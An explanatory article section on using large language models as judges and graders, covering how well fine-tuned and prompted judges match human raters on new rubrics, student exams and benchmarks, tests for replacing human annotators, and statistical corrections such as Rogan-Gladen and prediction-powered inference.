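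The case for fine-tuning is weaker for a teacher who has a few marked answers and a rubric that changes every term. Paramasivam and Rajkumar recommend RubriX when a few labelled examples from the new subject are available, but they haven't yet tested what those examples would add. Training it took only 2.8 hours on one graphics card, though that run used thousands of criteria.

Evaluators can also use a fine-tuned judge for some answers and a stronger model for the rest. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident. On the safety benchmark, this raised accuracy from 82.8% to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for every case.

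### Testing whether a judge reads a new rubric

Testing a fine-tuned judge on new rubrics isn't enough to show that it generalizes if everything else matches its training data. The first Prometheus, at 13 billion parameters, had a correlation with GPT-4's scores of 0.861 on rubrics from its training data and 0.860 on new ones, but about 0.47 on three outside benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version without any rubrics. Its correlation on the new-rubric test was still 0.745, compared with 0.847 for the same-sized version trained with rubrics. A judge can therefore pass most of that test by telling good answers from bad ones in general.

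*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) has a better design. It uses 500 student essays that people had scored from 0 to 4 on six critical-thinking rubrics. In the hardest test, both the essays and the rubrics were new to the judge. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.372 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.399 | 0.353 |
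| Same, also trained to rate six general traits | 0.436 | 0.403 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 0.492 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.532 | 0.450 |

The traits are qualities that underlie all the rubrics, such as how clearly the essay states its claim and whether it considers other views. Another model supplied the trait ratings, and nobody checked them against human ratings. Fine-tuning modestly improved accuracy on new rubrics here, but GPT-5 did better without fine-tuning. All the rubrics concern critical thinking in the same kind of essay, so a rubric for chemistry answers would be a harder test.

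Because each essay has scores on several rubrics, data like these also allow a more direct check. First subtract each rubric's average from its scores, separately for the judge and the people, so that a generally harsh rubric doesn't affect the result. Then, for each essay and each pair of new rubrics, calculate

gap = (score on rubric 1) − (score on rubric 2)

and correlate the judge's gaps with the human gaps. A judge that gives an essay the same overall mark whatever the rubric will have gaps of zero, even if its ordinary correlation with people is high. A judge that reads the rubrics should give a well-evidenced but one-sided essay a high score for evidence and a low one for considering other views. It is also worth running the judge once with the rubrics shuffled between criteria, since its agreement with people ought to fall.

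## Using judges alongside human graders

Judges can become more consistent with one another without agreeing any more with human graders. Agreement among judges is easy to measure because it needs no human grading, but it isn't enough to show that the scores are right.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rubrics bring judges' scores closer to people's. Five judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. A model split most of the rubrics into clauses, and Han and Kim used a fifth of the data to find the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. The model then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

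On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and 0.074 over the control. Agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (tau changed by −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A disputed clause probably has several reasonable readings. Rewriting it gets the judges to settle on one, which may not be the one the experts had in mind.

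How much we can trust agreement between judges seems to depend on what they are scoring. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Of the three qualities scored, "task quality" covers constraints that a rater can check, and the paper treats the other two as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

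| Quality | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as well as the people did, but much less well with the people. Adding judges wouldn't fix this. If every pair correlated as in the table, the average of a very large panel of judges would correlate with one person at

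(judge–person correlation) / √(judge–judge correlation)

which is 0.207 / √0.356, or about 0.35. The average of a very large panel of people would reach √0.357, or about 0.60.

Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that it is a common mistake to compare a judge's correlation with the average of several raters against the correlation between two individual raters. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to match. When they correlated the judges with the average of all three raters, the figure for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which is above the 0.474 between two people.

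As with panels of small judges, combining scores didn't help in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The median of three judges' scores was less accurate than the most accurate single judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points.

### Where judges match people on single criteria

Judges do much better on specific criteria. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux. Its criteria come from expert maintainers' reviews of the same proposals, and researchers checked every criterion. Two people independently decided 852 criterion verdicts and agreed on 89.6% of them (a kappa of 0.75). A single judge agreed with one of the two people on 89.9% on average (a kappa of 0.74).

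The benchmark uses the majority of nine verdicts, three each from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. That majority matched one reviewer on 92.4% of the criteria and the other on 89.7%. It matched both on 95.8% of the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, but that figure excludes the 89 where they disagreed. The percentages imply that the majority matched the first reviewer on about 56 of those 89 and the second on about 33.

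Leaving out disputed items has a larger effect in *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written financial reports. Three analysts with about ten years' experience each and three judges decided whether reports met specific criteria, for 4,052 items in all. Both panels were unanimous on 2,867 items, and their verdicts matched on 98.67% of those. Across all items, the two panels' majority verdicts matched 90.42% of the time, which means they matched on only about 70% of the other 1,185.

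The first figure is so high because it counts only unanimous items, which tend to be the clear ones. Suppose half of all items are so clear that everyone gives the same verdict, and on the other half all six graders toss a coin. The two panels' majority verdicts will match on 75% of all items. But both panels will be unanimous on only one in 16 of the coin-toss items, so counting only unanimous items raises the match rate to 97% with the same graders.

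The 90.42% is still a good result. On average, a judge and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items, slightly more than the 81.1% for two analysts. In both studies, though, AI systems produced the texts.

### Real students, single answers and whole exams

Students' reasoning seems harder for judges to score than a model's. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 handwritten high-school mathematics answers and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. The same experts graded both sets. The table shows the share of answers on which each judge was off by at least two points.

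| Judge | Students' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the students' answers and was never off by two points. With only 50 answers, the true rate of two-point misses could still be as high as about 6%, which is far below any judge's rate. In the cases examined, Gemini often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

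Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, report much better results on two university computer-science exams, taken by 570 and 1,038 students. Two people had graded every student. On the first exam, their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, while Gemini 3 Flash's totals were off by 1.64 from the average of the two. This comparison again favours the judge, because averaging the two graders removes some of their noise. A fairer test treats the judge as a third grader. With J for the judge's mark and G₁ and G₂ for the two people's,

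d = ½(|J − G₁| + |J − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

If the two human graders gave 28 and 31 and the judge gave 30, then d = ½(2 + 1) − 3 = −1.5. A negative average means the judge differs from the human graders less than they differ from each other. The average was −0.54 marks for Gemini 3 Flash, statistically indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.5, and +1.13 marks for Claude Opus 5.

The results are better partly because the human graders disagreed more, so their agreement with each other was easier to match. The figures are also for whole exams, where errors on different questions partly cancel. *Competitive LLM Assessment* (Sandan, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.948 between a judge and experts on whole university exams, but only about 0.6 on single questions. The exam-takers in that dataset were language models, which may differ more in ability than the students in one class.

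Such a jump doesn't require a very good judge. Suppose the judge's and the expert's scores correlate 0.6 on the same question, and any two scores on different questions correlate 0.3, whoever gives them. For the totals of a ten-question exam, the correlation is

(10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.3) / (10 + 90 × 0.3) = 33/37 ≈ 0.89

Severity doesn't cancel, however. A judge that is half a point too strict on every question takes five points off the total.

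An average can also hide individual questions that the judge can't grade reliably. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), which tested handwritten university exams, found a weighted kappa of 0.98 on multiple-choice questions and 0.65 to 0.74 on the four other question types, but two individual questions fell below 0.40. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives 0.70 as the usual minimum for automated scoring in practice. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the best judge's scores for 1,200 answers correlated at 0.888 with the human graders' scores, but agreement varied with the kind of thinking a question required.

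*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that weighted kappas sometimes varied as much within one study as between studies. Published results are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on a new exam.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three judges decide whether medical chatbot answers left out something a patient needed to know. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases. In another 45.2% their reasons overlapped, and in 30.2% the reasons were entirely different.

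One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge called for advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Both points seem reasonable, so a mismatch doesn't prove the judge was wrong. GPT-5 Mini also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a few hand-labelled examples. But someone who used the judge's comments to revise the answer would leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

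The judges were also bad at sorting complete answers from incomplete ones. Their area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. AUC is the chance that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random. On one of the two datasets, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying the clinicians' criteria, so some of the disagreement there is between models.

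### The alternative annotator test

A school or research team may want a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge can replace a human grader. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues gives one. It needs at least three people who have scored the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. On each item, check whether the judge's score or that person's score is closer to the scores of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
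2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge was at least as close, and the share on which the person was.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

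Suppose that on 100 answers the judge is closer 12 times, the teacher is closer 18 times, and they tie 70 times. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.82 and the teacher's is 0.88. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2, where the test statistic is about −2.6, but not with an allowance of 0.1, where it is about −0.7. Experts get the larger allowance because they cost more, so a judge that is slightly worse than the human graders can pass if they are experts and fail if they are crowdworkers. That may be sensible for a research budget, but a student has no reason to accept a less accurate mark because teachers are expensive.

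Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

Many datasets don't have the same people scoring every item, and the test in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require them to. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human scores each, replaces one score per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the judge included has to stay above 0.56 in at least 95% of the samples.

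Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, 35.3% of judge-dataset combinations passed the test with a standard prompt and 47.3% with each judge's best prompt. The second figure is probably a little optimistic, because a prompt can come out best partly by chance. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the human graders agree too little for there to be much shared judgment to preserve.

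A judge can pass either test and still grade one group of students badly, so anyone planning to use it for marks should also check its errors by question and by type of student.

### A second marker

A person and a judge can mark the same work independently, with a second person reviewing it if the marks differ by more than a set amount. The first person should mark before seeing the judge's score. SummEval's experts agreed much more after they had seen each other's scores, and a teacher could be similarly swayed by the judge's. It also makes sense to subtract the judge's average bias before comparing the marks, because otherwise a harsh judge would send nearly everything to the second person.

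Habibullah and colleagues' results support this use, since their best judges were at least as close to the human graders as the graders were to each other. They fine-tuned five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 question grades from the two exams. On new students from the same exams, all five did at least as well as a human grader. A university with enough double-marked exams could therefore fine-tune a model and run it on its own machines as a second marker.

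A judge that marks every student could also help find graders whose marking differs too much from the others'. On the first exam, the average gap between the two graders in a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks, and students could not choose their pair.

When graders disagree about what the rubric means, however, a judge's score can't resolve the disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, all three judges named the provision missing from the answer that examiners had scored 1, 7 and 8. The judges' explanations would have shown the examiners what they disagreed about, but the exam board would still have to decide how many marks to deduct for the omission.

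### Referring disputed items to a person

A cheaper approach is to have judges score everything and send only the doubtful cases to a person, usually those on which several judges disagree. In the financial benchmark, the three judges disagreed on 616 of the 4,052 items (15%), and the analysts disagreed with each other on 60% of those, so disagreement among judges is a useful warning. But the analysts also disagreed on 569 items where the judges were unanimous, so this rule would have caught only 39% of the items the analysts disagreed on.

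Errors that all the judges share are a bigger problem, because comparing the judges' answers doesn't reveal them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at 83 errors that Jev, TypeSafe's judge, made with high confidence. In all 83 cases, the median answer of three other judges was the same wrong answer.

A person should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed items. If they check 60 and find no errors, the error rate among the rest is probably below 5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). It also seems wise to have a person review every score close to the pass mark, where a small error can change the outcome.

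*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes a more cautious workflow in which the model grades the exams, an audit compares the submissions with one another, and a person approves the results. This saves less time than referral, but it may catch errors that the judges share.

### Feedback without a mark

A judge can also comment on a draft or a practice answer without giving a score that counts. A wrong comment usually does less harm than a wrong mark, because the student can ignore it or ask about it. But feedback depends entirely on the judge's reasons, and DeLucia and colleagues' results show that those reasons can be flawed even when the verdict is right.

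Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, recommend that a teacher check each model-written reply before the student sees it. They built a judge that scores these replies from 0 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's. It gave the same score as an expert 55% of the time and was within one point 91.66% of the time. They had adjusted the judge's prompt on the same 100 replies used to measure this agreement, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

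Some checks can catch problems before experts review a system. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, which concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene students, first checks for missing or constant scores, then for judges that favour models from their own family, and also for whether the choice between two coaching models depends on the judge. These checks revealed replies that had been cut off partway. Only the last planned step can show whether the judges are right. In that step, experts will grade the coach's feedback without seeing the judges' scores, but this hasn't happened yet.

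### Correcting large-scale scores with a human-labelled sample

When only an average matters, such as the pass rate of a model on 10,000 answers, a judge can score everything and people can label a random sample to correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It works like the earlier correction for additive scores. With p for the judge's pass rate, and a and b again for the shares of good answers it passes and bad answers it fails,

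true pass rate = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 69% of the 10,000 answers. People label 200 of the 10,000 and pass 120. The judge passes 108 of those 120, so a = 0.90, and fails 56 of the 80 that people failed, so b = 0.70. The corrected pass rate is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.60 = 65%.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. With h for the human pass rate in the sample and pₛ for the judge's pass rate in the same sample,

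estimate = h + λ(p − pₛ)

Here h is 0.60 and pₛ is (108 + 24) / 200 = 0.66. The judge passed a slightly higher share of the answers in the full set than in the sample, which suggests that the sampled answers were a little worse than average. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by the full difference of 0.03, to 63%. A refined version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which gives a λ of about 0.63 in this example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares PPI++ with Rogan and Gladen's correction.

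| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 69.0% | 0.5 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60.0% | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 65.0% | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 63.0% | 3.0 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.63 | 61.9% | 2.7 |

The judge's own figure has a small standard error, but that error doesn't include the judge's bias. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than the human labels alone, because it uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and then magnifies any mistake in them by dividing by a + b − 1, which is 0.60. With a judge close to guessing, a + b − 1 might be 0.1, and dividing by it would magnify mistakes tenfold.

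PPI++ is the best choice in this example, but the gain is modest. To get a standard error of 2.7 points without a judge, people would have to label about 320 answers instead of 200. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore replace about 120 human labels, and a more accurate judge would replace more.

One practical advantage of the older correction is that its estimates of a and b can be reused for other models, whereas PPI++ needs new human labels for each model. But reuse works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's answers. *RealMath-Eval* gives good reason to doubt that these rates carry over to student work, since all four judges made more large errors on students' answers than on models'. Error rates measured on model-written answers therefore shouldn't be used to correct a class's results.

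### Marks for individual students

These corrections fix an average but don't show which verdicts were wrong. If the true pass rate in the example is 62%, the judge wrongly failed about 620 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly passed about 1,140. These individual errors hardly matter for comparing models, but they matter a great deal when the judge is grading students.

The evidence doesn't support letting a judge give a student a mark that counts unless a person checks it. One reason is that the mark can depend on which judge the school picked. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three judges with instructors on 3,041 university answers. All three judges' scores correlated with the instructors' at about 0.8, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.55 points too low on average and Qwen-flash 1.28 points too high.

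Small changes to the prompt can do even more damage. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that told the judge to be harsh and "never give partial credit" if the code didn't run. On the first exam, the average error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of 17 open-weight models, and three of them gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 marks to 4.43. On the second exam, the same preamble made seven of the open-weight models more accurate, because they had been too lenient before. A teacher who tested a judge on last year's exam and then reworded the prompt would no longer know how accurate it was. Fine-tuning on graded exams nearly eliminated the effect, but Habibullah and colleagues still say that important grades require human oversight. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues likewise recommend using judges to complement human graders.

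The case for replacing human graders with a model is stronger when the graders aren't experts. In RAND's small pilot, GPT-4.1, now an old model, came closer to the experts' essay scores than trained administrative assistants did. If the alternative to the model is a hurried assistant or a crowdworker, insisting on a human grader may make the scores worse. An organisation that relies on such graders could have experts score about 100 items, compare the judge's scores and the graders' scores with the experts', and use whichever comes closer, with an expert available for appeals.
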